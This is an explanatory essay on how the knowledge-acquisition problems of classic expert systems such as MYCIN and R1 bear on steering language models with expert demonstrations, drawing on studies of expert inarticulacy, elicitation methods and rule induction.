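# What expert systems teach about steering language models with expert examples

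## What was knowledge engineering, and what is steering by demonstration?

An expert system is a computer program that reproduces a specialist's decisions in a narrow field, usually by applying written if-then rules. In 1965, researchers at Stanford University began work on DENDRAL, an early and influential expert system that inferred the structure of organic molecules from instrument readings. By the 1980s, companies and hospitals were trying such programs on jobs such as diagnosing lung disease, configuring computers and interpreting measurements from oil wells. Knowledge engineering was the work of getting knowledge from experts for these programs, encoding it, testing it and keeping it current.

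Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have brought back a similar job. A company that wants a model to answer customers the way its best employees do has to convey to it what those employees know. The company can write instructions, much as knowledge engineers wrote rules. It can also supply demonstrations, a small set of worked cases that each show an input and what an expert did with it. Knowledge engineers had lasting trouble with rules, so anyone who relies on demonstrations has a practical reason to ask whether they cause the same trouble.

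### The parts of an expert system

In *Expert Systems*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) took the word "expert" to imply narrow specialization as well as competence, and they attributed much of the success of expert systems to that specialization.

MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that advised doctors on blood infections and meningitis, shows how the parts fitted together. Its rule base grew to about 500 if-then rules. Its working facts described the current patient, including which cultures the laboratory had grown, what the organisms looked like, and which drugs the patient was taking. An inference engine, a general program that contained no medical knowledge, applied the rules to the facts. Each fact carried a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), so the program could store both "this organism is Pseudomonas" at 0.8 and "this organism is E. coli"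 at 0.15.

Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* includes Rule 36: if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped, and anaerobic (it grows without oxygen), then there is suggestive evidence, at strength 0.6, that it belongs to the group Bacteroides.

Suppose the program has to identify an organism from a patient's blood. The inference engine retrieves every rule whose conclusion concerns identity, including Rule 36, and checks the conditions. The doctor has already typed in "gram-negative" and "rod", so two of Rule 36's conditions hold, but the facts contain nothing yet about oxygen. The engine makes that its next goal. It tries any rules that could settle the point, and if they fail, it prints a question for the doctor. Once the doctor enters "anaerobic", all three conditions hold and the engine records a new fact: Bacteroides, 0.6. If the doctor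 cannot answer, the engine drops the rule and continues with the others. If the doctor is only 0.8 sure, the engine takes the lowest certainty among the conditions, here 0.8, and weakens the conclusion in proportion. Programmers call this search backward chaining because it runs from the desired conclusion back to the facts needed.

Engineers learned the hard way to keep the rules separate from the engine. In the earliest version of DENDRAL, the atomic weight of carbon was written into the program code, and adding an element or isotope meant rewriting a function. Once the knowledge was stored separately, engineers could change it or replace it entirely without touching the rest of the program. They built PUFF, which interpreted breathing tests at a San Francisco hospital, by replacing MYCIN's rules about infections with 55 rules about lungs.

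### The knowledge engineer and the bottleneck

The term "knowledge engineering" came out of a 1968 conversation between the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and a colleague, Donald Michie. Feigenbaum, whom the interviewer in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Edward Feigenbaum* (2007) introduces as the father of expert systems, described DENDRAL to Michie, who called it "epistemological engineering". Feigenbaum recalled in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977) that the phrase was clever but unpronounceable, and that "knowledge engineering" was the simpler version.

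A knowledge engineer worked with a specialist, learned enough of the vocabulary to ask sensible questions, and helped decide which concepts the program would need. The MYCIN team, in *Knowledge Engineering*, judged this stage the hardest. The next step was to write the rules. In a 1974 session, the user typed in rough English that a gram-negative, anaerobic rod that came from the blood and probably entered through the gut is probably a Bacteroides. The program prompted for a certainty from 1 to 10, the user entered 9, and the program printed its own version of the rule for approval. Rule 36, which lacked two of these conditions, gave the conclusion a strength of 0.6, while the new rule gave it 0.9. Both figures were judgments, not calculations from patient records, and the team found that some experts wanted to look at similar rules before choosing a number.

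After that, the work was a loop. The expert told the engineer which rules to add or change, and the engineer changed them and reran old cases to see whether anything had broken. If something had, they discussed it and started again. If not, the expert tried new cases, and they started again when one went wrong. They stopped when a substantial number of new cases had passed. Bobrow and colleagues advised engineers to watch experts solve real cases rather than settle for a description of how they did it. For Pride, a Xerox system for designing the paper path in copiers, the written record of the experts' knowledge ran to over 20 closely typed pages, with more than 100 pages of appendixes, before anyone wrote any code.

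Feigenbaum's 1977 paper calls the acquisition of this knowledge "the bottleneck problem" in building useful systems. Experience with DENDRAL and its successors had persuaded Feigenbaum that a program's performance came mainly from its specialist knowledge, and only secondarily from the power of its inference method. MYCIN's simple inference engine was good enough. But if performance depends mainly on knowledge, and knowledge gets into the program only through long sessions between two people, then those sessions limit how quickly the rest of the work can proceed.

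The severity of the bottleneck depended on the task. PUFF took under 50 hours of the expert's time and under 20 person-weeks of the engineers', and its diagnoses agreed with the expert's roughly 90 to 100 percent of the time on 150 new cases. But few projects had PUFF's combination of a small problem, measured inputs and a ready-made engine. *Knowledge Acquisition*, a retrospective on the computer scientist Tom Gruber's research, names the bottleneck as the main reason expert systems never became ubiquitous. Gruber wrote his doctoral thesis on the problem and may see it as larger than others would. The retrospective also acknowledges that ordinary databases were far easier to build and maintain.

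Slowness was partly a symptom. Underneath it lay difficulties that more hours or faster typing would not have cured.

Inarticulacy is an expert's inability to fully state the knowledge that guides their decisions. Feigenbaum thought inarticulacy, rather than unwillingness to share, kept much expert knowledge private, because the expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing."

A coverage gap is a kind of case for which the rules or examples give no guidance, or the wrong guidance. PUFF's expert found both kinds of gap during testing, and was sometimes surprised and sometimes frustrated when wrong diagnoses followed logically from the current rules. Bobrow and colleagues also noted that such rules are often written without their limits, so when the engine applies a rule that is sound for ordinary patients to an extraordinary one, nothing in the rule shows that it may not hold.

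The maintenance burden is the work of keeping a specification correct as the world, the task or the software changes. It could stay heavy even for a successful system such as XCON, which configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation.

Some researchers of the time wanted experts to pass their knowledge to machines without a programmer in between. Gruber proposed that a machine should observe an expert completing a task and then prompt the expert for the reasons behind each decision. Language models have made the first step, observing the expert, common.

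### Steering a language model with demonstrations

A language model is a program that produces text in response to a prompt, the text that a person or organization gives it. Its output depends on its weights, a very large collection of numbers. Developers set the weights by training the model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous amount of writing, and then train it further to be a useful assistant. This training gives the model a prior, meaning what it tends to do or expect before it is given any examples. MYCIN could not give any advice about an infection without its rules, but a language model will write a passable answer to an angry customer without a single example. Demonstrations only have to move the model from the answer it would have given to the answer the expert wants.

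One of the two ways to supply demonstrations is to place them in the prompt, ahead of the new case. These are called in-context examples. They leave the model's weights unchanged and affect the output only as part of the text the model responds to, so they have to be included each time. *Prompting best practices*, Anthropic's guide to its Claude models, describes examples as one of the most reliable ways to steer format, tone and structure, and says that a few well-made ones also improve accuracy and consistency. It warns that the examples should vary enough that the model does not pick up unintended patterns.

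Fine-tuning is further training of a model, here on a set of demonstrations. An organization prepares a file of prompts, each paired with the right response, and training adjusts the model's weights until it produces outputs like those in the file. The prompt can then omit the examples. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of 10 examples, reports improvements with 50 to 100, and recommends starting with 50 carefully made ones. If those 50 change nothing, it advises rethinking the task or the prompt before collecting more.

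The choice affects how easily people can revise the examples later. They can correct an in-context example by editing text, but they have to train a fine-tuned model again. In its help pages, OpenAI advises people to try a prompt with no examples, then one with a few, and to fine-tune only if neither works. Written instructions can accompany the demonstrations in both methods. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* cautions that a model trained without them has to learn "entirely through demonstration" and may need more examples.

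The choice is also narrowing for many organizations. According to its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning in May 2026 to organizations that had never used it, and from January 6, 2027 even active customers cannot start new training jobs. Organizations can still fine-tune models whose weights they can download, but those that use OpenAI's models will mostly put their examples in the prompt.

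### One policy, written as rules and as examples

Suppose the head of customer service at a mail-order clothing company has a policy on complaints: apologize only when the company is at fault. A knowledge engineer might have written the policy like this.

1. If the company caused the problem, apologize and put it right.
2. If the company did not cause the problem, explain what happened and offer help, without apologizing.
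3. If nobody knows yet who caused the problem, promise to find out, and do not apologize in the meantime.

Someone steering a language model might instead ask the head of customer service to answer four real complaints, and use the replies as demonstrations.

| The complaint | The expert's reply |
|---|---|
| The warehouse sent shoes in the wrong size. | "We sent you the wrong size, and I'm sorry. The right pair leaves today, and you can keep the box for the return." |
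| A parcel went to the customer's old address, which the customer had entered on the order. | "The parcel went to the address on your order, which was the old one. Once it comes back we can send it on for the usual postage." |
| The company charged a card twice. | "We charged you twice, and I'm sorry. The second payment will be back in your account within three days." |
| A wool jumper shrank in a hot wash. | "The label asks for a cold wash, and wool shrinks in a hot one. We can't refund it, but soaking it in cool water and easing it back into shape sometimes helps." |

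The rules don't define "caused", so it is unclear whether the company caused the problem when a courier it hired loses a parcel, or when its website automatically fills in a customer's old address. The rules also don't define an apology. A strict reader of rule 2 would cut "I'm sorry to hear about your jumper", even though it doesn't admit fault. Nor do the rules cover how a reply should sound. The expert's four replies are all short, start by stating the cause plainly and end with something practical. A newcomer could copy that manner from the table even if nobody had described it.

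The table does not state the policy. The four replies fit "apologize only when the company is at fault", but they fit "apologize unless the customer is to blame" equally well, since the customer is to blame in both cases without an apology. The two readings would differ if a storm delayed a delivery. Rule 2 rules out an apology in that case, but the examples leave it open. The replies also fit a third reading, "apologize whenever the company bears the cost", which a model could follow instead. None of the replies deals with a complaint whose cause is still unknown, a case that rule 3 settles.

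Neither version gives the reason for the policy, and in some cases the right reply depends on that reason. The company's lawyers may worry that an apology admits liability, in which case "I'm sorry to hear about your jumper" is harmless. Or the head of customer service may think that customers are tired of automatic apologies, in which case the policy was meant to prevent that sentence.

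## Why could experts not state what they knew?

Researchers have given three main explanations for why experts could not state what they knew. Practice may make a skill so automatic that the expert stops noticing its steps. Some knowledge may be tacit, meaning that people can use it but cannot put it into words. Or experts may justify a decision when the engineer wanted to know how they reached it. These explanations call for different remedies. Patient questioning might recover steps that an expert no longer notices, but an expert who is justifying a decision will respond with more justifications.

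### What R1's experts left out

An unusually frank record of the problem concerns R1, which the Digital Equipment Corporation called XCON. Digital let customers pick their own components, so most of the computers it sold were one of a kind. R1 took an order, added any missing components and drew diagrams that showed technicians where to put them all. John McDermott, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, started work on R1 in December 1978 with a few days' tutoring and two manuals.

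McDermott (1980) explained in *R1* that the experts had a clear picture of the whole job and could list its subtasks in order. Within a subtask, they regularly described what to do and the exceptions. So McDermott took the subtasks one at a time, asked which actions might be appropriate, and pressed for the exceptions to each. The experts usually replied that they had already stated all the relevant knowledge.

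Once R1 could process orders, experts would look at its diagrams, look strangely at McDermott, and ask how the program could have done that. They had never mentioned some crucial conditions in the interviews. Few of these conditions were esoteric, and they usually seemed obvious once the experts explained them.

Two of R1's rules show how easily an expert could leave out a condition. The ordinary rule connects a power supply to a module once the module is in a cabinet, there is space beside it and a supply is available. A more specific rule applies when the module is a unibus adaptor, which also needs a regulator called the H7101. An expert asked when to connect a power supply could give the ordinary rule and think the answer was complete, but still notice at once that the regulator was missing from a diagram of an adaptor.

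To McDermott, configurers seemed to store their knowledge in a way that made it very hard to start from an action and recall its conditions. At work they went from a situation to an action. McDermott thought it less likely that the questioning was at fault, though he wrote, "Perhaps I just don't know how to push." He therefore stopped asking for exceptions and worked from the program's mistakes. For each one, he found the rule responsible, then asked what the expert would have done differently and how the expert would have known to do it.

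McDermott recalled in *The Formative Years* (1981) that R1 grew from about 250 rules to about 750 in five months. Discussing one mistake often yielded several rules, because it reminded the expert of related situations. Handling special situations took twice as much knowledge as the basic task. The experts insisted that they had nothing to add on two subtasks, so McDermott wrote those parts as fixed procedures, but he later discovered that the experts had been wrong.

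In October and November 1979, Digital tested whether R1 could replace its human configurers. Six experts checked R1's output for the 50 most recent orders, in batches of ten. They spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about one on each of the others, according to the 1981 account; the 1980 report gives one to two hours for each. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and R1 configured the orders correctly on a second run. Ten of the mistakes concerned details finer than those the human configurers normally worked out. The experts were extremely impressed, and Digital began using R1.

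From May to December 1980, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40 percent of orders. Roughly two-fifths of these reports, covering about one order in six, came from wrong or missing configuration knowledge. Others were mistaken, or came from typing errors or faulty component descriptions. People at Digital had expected R1 to get at least 90 percent of orders right. In retrospect, McDermott thought that R1 had been a very inexperienced configurer when it passed its test, because it had handled only a tiny fraction of the possible orders. The six experts could judge the 50 configurations they were shown, but seeing those 50 could not remind them of everything else they knew.

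### Practice and automatic skill

In *What Kind of Expert Should a System Be?* (1983), the psychologist Paul Johnson described a paradox of expertise, in which people lose awareness of the knowledge they use in a task as they master it. A learner driver thinks about the clutch, the mirror and the gear lever separately. After a few years, the driver changes gear while talking about something else, and would have to watch their own feet to describe how they do it. Shadbolt, in *Eliciting Expertise*, likewise described expertise so routine that experts no longer knew what they did or why.

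Studies of surgeons have measured this kind of loss. For *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Reveal the Instructional Limitations of Experts...* (2014), Maura Sullivan, Richard Clark and colleagues filmed three expert surgeons teaching cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. They compared the lessons with a list of steps that they had compiled from detailed interviews with surgeons. On average, the teachers left out 51 percent of the actions and 73 percent of the decisions. They explained how to perform an action only 13 percent of the time.

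The researchers also interviewed the three teachers. When the surgeons described the operation on their own, they covered 44 percent of the steps. The interviewer then used cognitive task analysis, going back through the task and asking at each point what the expert decides, what the alternatives are and which signs the expert uses to choose among them. This raised the share of steps covered to 66 percent. In an earlier study of an emergency repair to the artery in the thigh, Clark, Sullivan and colleagues (2012) found that surgeons who described the procedure unaided omitted nearly 70 percent of the necessary decisions.

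These studies are small, and their reference lists came from the same kind of interview that performed best, which biases the comparison in its favor. Teachers may also reasonably leave some things for students to see for themselves. But these factors don't easily explain the size of the omissions or the effect of prompting. When questioned, the three surgeons supplied about two-fifths of what they had left out. The rest was on the list because other surgeons had mentioned it, which is a good reason to interview more than one.

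Automatic skill explains R1 less well, because R1's experts readily described the everyday steps and left out the exceptions. If practice made knowledge harder to report, the everyday steps should have been the hardest to describe. McDermott's idea about memory fits better, since a general question about power supplies doesn't bring a particular adaptor to mind.

### Tacit knowledge

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." His example was that people can pick a familiar face out of a crowd of thousands without being able to say how. In an earlier book, he gave a formula for staying upright on a bicycle: for a given angle of imbalance, the rider should steer along a curve whose sharpness is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Cyclists do not know this formula, and learning it would not help them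 ride.

If much of an expert's knowledge were like that, rules would have been the wrong way to record it, however good the interviewer. But "tacit" covers several kinds of knowledge, which the sociologist Harry Collins separated in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could state but don't, whether because they are keeping it secret, don't realize that the listener lacks it, or don't know that it matters. Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to the body, like balance on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people acquire it by living in that society. Riding in traffic requires it, because the rider has to sense what other road users expect, which differs between cities and changes over time.

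The conditions missing from R1 were relational, and the experts stated them easily once they saw a bad diagram. In most classic expert systems, a person typed in facts and the program printed a conclusion, so somatic knowledge mattered less than Polanyi's examples suggest. It was still needed at times, for instance when a doctor had to feel a swelling before typing "yes". Collective knowledge is harder to do without. The head of customer service at the clothing company knows how an apology sounds to customers this year, and no list of conditions would fully convey that.

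Tacit knowledge is a difficult explanation to test, because when an interviewer fails to get something out of an expert, the knowledge may be impossible to state or the interviewer may have asked the wrong question. If a better question gets the answer, the knowledge was relational. If nobody had then asked the surgeons about each decision, 44 percent would have looked like the limit of what they could say.

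### Justifying instead of reporting

Both of these explanations treat the expert's account as incomplete, but it may also be wrong. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking 52 shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Position made a large difference, with 40 percent of the shoppers choosing the pair on the far right and 12 percent the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied it when the researchers suggested it.

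Nisbett and Wilson also found that outsiders who only heard about an experiment guessed much the same causes for the participants' behavior as the participants themselves gave. They concluded that people often explain their own behavior by drawing on common ideas about what causes such behavior, rather than by looking inward. The stocking experiment shows that a person can sincerely and without hesitation give an explanation that has little to do with what happened. However, the shoppers were not experts, and they had no good reason to report because the stockings were identical.

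A team in Sydney reached a similar view from maintaining Garvan ES1, an expert system that added clinical comments to laboratory reports so that family doctors could interpret them. Compton and Jansen (1990), in *Diabetes expert systems*, traced the system's problems to the way experts talk about their decisions. They argued that experts never report how they reach a decision, but instead justify why it is correct. The justification varies with the context in which someone asks for it. It is accurate and adequate in that context, but problems arise when an engineer uses it outside that context.

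*Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009) illustrates the argument with animals. Someone who has seen a frog and a leopard says that the first animal is a frog because it croaks. That is a good reason, since leopards don't croak. But when a toad turns up and also croaks, "if it croaks, it is a frog" is false as a general rule. The person made no mistake, because they chose a feature that separated the frog from the only alternative in view.

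The clothing company's policy could have begun in the same way. Suppose someone asked the head of customer service why the reply about the shrunken jumper didn't apologize, and the answer was "we only apologize when we're at fault". That answer distinguishes the jumper from the wrong-sized shoes, but the head of customer service may never have meant it to decide what to write to a customer whose parcel was delayed by a storm.

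Richards attributes experts' inability to state what they know to the nature of expertise, not to a failing in the expert. Richards notes that when nobody was interviewing the specialists at the Garvan Institute, they looked at a case, made a recommendation and, if asked, pointed to features of the case that supported it. Compton's group designed ripple-down rules around that habit, so that an expert's reason applies only in the context where the expert gave it.

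Compton and Jansen's "never" is stronger than their evidence, which came mainly from maintaining one system. *Assessing Responses to Situated Cognition* (Menzies, 1996) describes an experiment by Mildred Shaw that gives their claim some further support. Geologists each built a model of the same subject, and twelve weeks later they reviewed their own models and one another's. One geologist understood only three-fifths of her own model and 31 percent of a colleague's, and she agreed with 8 percent of the colleague's. If a model recorded what its maker knew, twelve weeks should have made little difference. But forgetting could explain some of the drop in her understanding, and so could labels that made sense only when she wrote them.

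There is also evidence that knowledge can be reused outside its original context. Menzies cites a team that built nine applications from a kit of 13 general problem-solving components in one to 17 days each, compared with 63 to 250 days without the kit. But Menzies faulted the study for not controlling what the programs had to do, and thought that neither side of the debate had run a decisive experiment.

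Some researchers went much further than Compton and Jansen. William Clancey, who had worked on MYCIN, even said that there is no knowledge in the mind, as Compton (2013) recalled in *Situated cognition and knowledge acquisition research*. Others saw no strong reason to abandon the traditional view that people store knowledge and retrieve it. Clancey (1992) replied in *Representations of Knowing* that they had not appreciated what was wrong with picturing knowledge as the contents of a storehouse. A knowledge engineer did not have to settle this dispute, because the rule about croaking fails on the toad whether the observer retrieved it or made it up on the spot.

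### Asking in better ways

The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon thought that critics of self-report had lumped good and bad methods together. In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), they argued that people can accurately report what they are attending to at the moment. Asking people to say their thoughts aloud as they work therefore captures the thoughts that pass through attention, while asking them afterward why they did something encourages them to theorize about their behavior. Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best later pooled 94 studies in *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (2011). They found that thinking aloud had almost no effect on how well people performed, but that asking people to explain themselves did.

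So a report made during a task can be reliable without being complete. Ericsson and Simon themselves say that a process that has become automatic does not pass through attention, and that thinking aloud cannot reveal it. Their defense therefore works better against Nisbett and Wilson's objection than against Johnson's.

Knowledge engineers questioned experts in several ways. In a structured interview, the engineer works through questions planned in advance, as McDermott did with his questions about subtasks, actions and exceptions. In protocol analysis, the expert thinks aloud while solving a case, and the engineer records and transcribes the session, then picks out statements that could become rules. Both methods rely on the expert's ability to put knowledge into words.

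In other methods, the expert makes a judgment first and explains it afterward. In a card sort, the engineer writes the names of objects or cases on cards, and the expert sorts them into piles and says what the cards in each pile have in common. The expert then sorts the cards again on a different basis, and continues until no new basis comes to mind. A rock might go in the "coarse-grained" pile in one round and the "pale" pile in the next, and the engineer can combine the two into a rule for identifying it. In a laddered grid, the engineer starts from one concept and moves up and down a hierarchy by asking questions such as "what is this an example of?" and "how would you tell these two apart?"

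The psychologist George Kelly developed repertory grids in the 1950s. The engineer picks three objects and asks the expert how two of them are alike and different from the third. For example, the three could be the complaints to the clothing company about the wrong-sized shoes, the double charge and the shrunken jumper. The head of customer service might answer that the company can fully fix the first two problems but not the jumper. The engineer turns this distinction into a scale, asks the expert to rate every other complaint on it, and then picks another three. If two complaints get identical ratings but the expert would answer them differently, some distinction is still missing, and the engineer asks for it. Neither the company's written rules nor its four sample replies mention whether a problem can be fixed, yet this may have shaped all four replies.

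Another method is a version of twenty questions, in which the engineer has a case in mind and the expert asks for information to solve it. The expert's requests show what they consider important and in what order. Schweickert, Burton and colleagues, in *Comparing knowledge elicitation techniques*, tried this alongside a structured interview and a card sort with specialists in lighting for factory inspection. Two engineers independently extracted rules from the transcripts, which was a sensible precaution because the resulting rules depend on the engineer as well as the expert.

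*The efficacy of knowledge elicitation techniques* (Burton, Shadbolt and colleagues, 1990), one of the few larger comparisons, tested the structured interview, protocol analysis, the card sort and the laddered grid in two fields where the task was classification, with eight experts in each. Protocol analysis was the least efficient, despite its popularity. An expert who thinks aloud mentions only what the current case requires, and someone then has to work through the transcript. This result is consistent with Ericsson and Simon, who defended the accuracy of think-aloud reports, not their yield per hour.

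The same researchers put people who knew nothing about the subject through the elicitation process as if they were experts, and these novices produced plausible-looking knowledge bases from common sense alone. Nisbett and Wilson found something similar with their outsiders. If a novice can supply rules that look right, an engineer cannot tell whether an expert's rules contain any expertise just by looking at them, and has to run them on cases.

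Counting the elicited rules is no better as a measure. In *Experimental evaluation of KA techniques and methods*, Shadbolt, O'Hara and Crow defined good elicited knowledge as all the knowledge the job requires and nothing else. Nobody can check an interview against that standard without already knowing everything the job requires. Experts are also scarce and differ in ability, so a method may win a comparison because it was tested with better experts.

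Some practitioners thought the difficulty was exaggerated. Alex d'Agapeyeff's company, Expertech, sold software for building expert systems, and its staff and customers had built some 2,000 knowledge bases with it. In *The nature of expertise and its elicitation for business expert systems*, d'Agapeyeff called it "something of a mystery" where the idea of the inarticulate expert had come from. He argued that a confident expert, in comfortable surroundings and with enough prompting, would talk long enough to exhaust any knowledge engineer. In one informal trial, 18 family doctors spent a weekend writing down how they diagnosed four routine conditions and agreed on draft knowledge bases, though these were far from complete.

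D'Agapeyeff had a product to sell and admitted that the evidence was mostly anecdotal. Many of the applications were also modest, such as guides to pension rules or advice on farm loans, where a few missing exceptions might do little harm. But the commentary agrees with McDermott on almost every point about how to get knowledge out of experts. Experts did not produce their know-how just by trying, or when asked a simple question. They needed sustained prompting, preferably in the setting where they used the knowledge. They rarely volunteered their checks and shortcuts, but when a new combination of circumstances made the program go wrong, an expert might state, apparently without thinking, a rule involving factors the engineer had never heard of. Getting started was the hardest part, because the program had to run before its mistakes could jog the expert's memory.

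## Did programs that learned from expert cases do better than written rules?

Experts who cannot state a rule can usually still decide a case. By the end of the 1970s, some researchers were therefore asking experts for decisions and using a program to infer general rules from those decisions, a method they called induction. Quinlan (1986) wrote in *Induction of Decision Trees* that one reason to try induction was that interviews typically yielded a few rules per day of work, while a complex system could need thousands. Michalski, Mozetic and colleagues (1986), in *The Multi-Purpose Incremental Learning System AQ15*, added that experts are better at supplying good examples than at turning their knowledge into rules.

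### How a program gets rules from cases

Quinlan's program ID3 produces a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a verdict. A small example uses 14 Saturday mornings, each described by its outlook, temperature, humidity and wind, and labeled as suitable or unsuitable for some activity. Nine of the 14 were suitable.

ID3 measures how much each possible question would reduce uncertainty about the label, and first asks the one that reduces it most. If a share p of the mornings is suitable, the uncertainty in bits is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p). This is 0 when all the mornings have the same label and 1 when they split evenly. With nine suitable mornings out of 14, it is 0.940. Asking about the outlook divides the mornings into three groups.

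| Outlook | Suitable | Unsuitable | Uncertainty (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 2 | 3 | 0.971 |
| Overcast | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Rain | 3 | 2 | 0.971 |

The remaining uncertainty, weighted by group size, is 5/14 × 0.971 + 4/14 × 0 + 5/14 × 0.971 = 0.694. Testing outlook therefore removes 0.246 bits. Humidity would remove 0.151, wind 0.048 and temperature 0.029, so ID3 tests outlook first. It then repeats the calculation inside each group that still has mixed labels. In the finished tree, which doesn't use temperature, overcast mornings are suitable, sunny ones are suitable if the humidity is normal, and rainy ones are suitable if there is no wind.

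Many other trees fit the same 14 mornings. Quinlan preferred simple trees because they seemed more likely to reflect a real pattern, and he tested them on cases that had not been used to build them. In one test, ID3 built trees from a random fifth of 715 chess positions, and they classified over 84 percent of the rest correctly. Always guessing the more common label would have scored about 65 percent.

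### The soybean experiment

*Learning by Being Told and Learning from Examples* (Michalski and Chilausky, 1980), from the University of Illinois, directly compared two sets of rules for diagnosing soybean diseases. Plant pathologists described how they made each diagnosis, and the researchers wrote these descriptions as the first set of rules. A program induced the second set from a few hundred plants that pathologists had already diagnosed. *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois* (Michalski, Davis and colleagues, 1983) explains how the resulting system, PLANT/ds, scored a plant against each rule.

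Suppose a grower reports in August that a plant has abnormal leaves with mildew on their upper surface, and that rainfall and temperatures have been normal. The pathologists' rule for powdery mildew has three main conditions, which carry 80 percent of the score: the month is August or September, the leaves are abnormal, and mildew is growing on the upper leaf surface. Two supporting conditions carry the other 20 percent: rainfall is below normal, and temperature is normal or higher. All the main conditions hold, so they average 1. Only the temperature condition holds among the supporting ones, so those average 0.5. The score is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

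The rule for downy mildew requires mildew on the lower surface. In the worked example, the plant fails that condition, meets the other main ones, and scores 0.79. Under the pathologists' rules, PLANT/ds discards any disease that scores below 0.65 and lists any disease within 0.2 of the best score as an alternative, so it would list powdery mildew first and downy mildew second. If the mildew had been on the lower surface, powdery mildew would have scored 0.64, just below the cutoff.

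The induced rules looked different. Each was a list of alternative combinations of signs. One combination for purple seed stain was normal leaves with abnormal seeds of normal size, with no mention of the color purple. The program searched for combinations that would separate one disease from the others in its training cases, and the color was apparently unnecessary for that.

The researchers ran both sets of rules on 340 diagnosed cases.

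| | Rules stated by pathologists | Rules induced from cases |
|---|---|---|
| Right disease ranked first | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Right disease first or among the alternatives | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |
| Average number of alternatives per case | 2.90 | 2.64 |

The stated rules failed to rank the right disease first in about 96 of the 340 cases, while the induced rules failed in about eight. Since pathologists had supplied the diagnoses, the induced rules matched what pathologists did much better than their own stated rules did.

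But the gap nearly closes if a diagnosis counts as correct whenever the right disease is among the listed alternatives. The stated rules almost always listed the right disease but often ranked it too low. The ranking depends on the arithmetic as well as on the pathologists' knowledge, and the researchers had simply assumed the 80 and 20 percent weights. Some of the 26-point difference may therefore come from how the researchers turned the descriptions into numbers.

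### How far to trust the soybean result

The induced rules still depended heavily on experts. Pathologists diagnosed the training cases, and a team that included pathologists chose the 41 descriptors, such as the month, the rainfall and the condition of the leaves. The team looked for descriptors that were relevant to soybean diseases and that a grower could judge without a microscope.

The researchers also tuned the scoring separately for each set of rules. They discarded diseases that scored below 0.65 for the stated rules and below 0.8 for the induced ones, and they used different formulas for combining alternative conditions. This was reasonable in that it let each set perform at its best, but settings chosen by experiment can make a system look better than it is if the experiment uses the test cases.

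Marion Edwards, a teaching fellow at the University of Buckingham, tried to check the scores in 1990 and 1991. *Soybean data explanation* (Bloedorn and Edwards, 1992) reproduces the correspondence. Edwards applied some of the stated rules by hand to the public version of the data and could not get the published results, even with the simple rule for brown stem rot. The file had the expected number of cases of each disease, with totals of 290 for training and 340 for testing, but it contained contradictions. In 144 cases, the stem was recorded as normal although the plant had fallen over. Edwards concluded that someone had probably swapped the codes for "yes" and "no". Michalski then supplied another file, which had 17 cases of each disease and clearly wasn't the original either.

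One of the published rules also looked wrong. The pathologists' rule for rhizoctonia root rot required below-normal rainfall, but all ten test plants with that disease in the public file had above-normal rainfall. If the computer ran the rule with the same mistake, a clerical error lowered the pathologists' score. Correcting the contradictions in the data raised the average identification rate in Edwards's own analysis only from 82.9 to 83.0 percent. So bad codes in the public file probably don't explain the failure to reproduce the scores, though other differences from the original data might.

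The induced rules' score has better support. *Large Soybean Database* (1988), the documentation for the public file, reports that a different learning method reached 97.1 percent with 290 training cases and 340 test cases. It also cites an explanation of why these data are so easy to predict. Learning from cases evidently worked well on soybeans, but how much better it did than the pathologists' rules is much less certain.

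The results were closer on harder problems. Michalski, Mozetic and colleagues tested AQ15, a descendant of the soybean program, on records from a cancer institute in Ljubljana. In each of four trials, they trained it on 70 percent of the patients and tested it on the rest. Its rules were right 60 to 68 percent of the time about whether breast cancer would recur, depending on how much the researchers trimmed them, while five specialists averaged 64 percent. The rules were right 29 to 41 percent of the time when locating a primary tumor among 22 possible sites, compared with averages of 42 percent for four cancer specialists and 32 percent for four internists.

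AQ15 was compared with doctors making decisions, which is a harder test than comparison with rules that doctors had stated, and it did about as well as the specialists. Longer rules did not always help: for breast cancer, the full rule base of 160 conditions scored 60 percent, while a version with seven conditions scored 68 percent.

### Models that beat the judge they copy

Psychologists had already found that a program trained on an expert's decisions could do better than the expert. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) used the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists, who had each rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic based on the patients' scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the 11 scores that best predicted that psychologist's ratings, without using the patients' actual diagnoses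 to set the weights.

Goldberg then compared the psychologists' ratings and those of their models with the actual diagnoses. The typical psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses and the typical model's 0.31, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The models also tended to be more accurate than the psychologists when Goldberg built them on a small set of patients and tested them on new ones. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) counted 26 of the 29 psychologists as less accurate than their own models.

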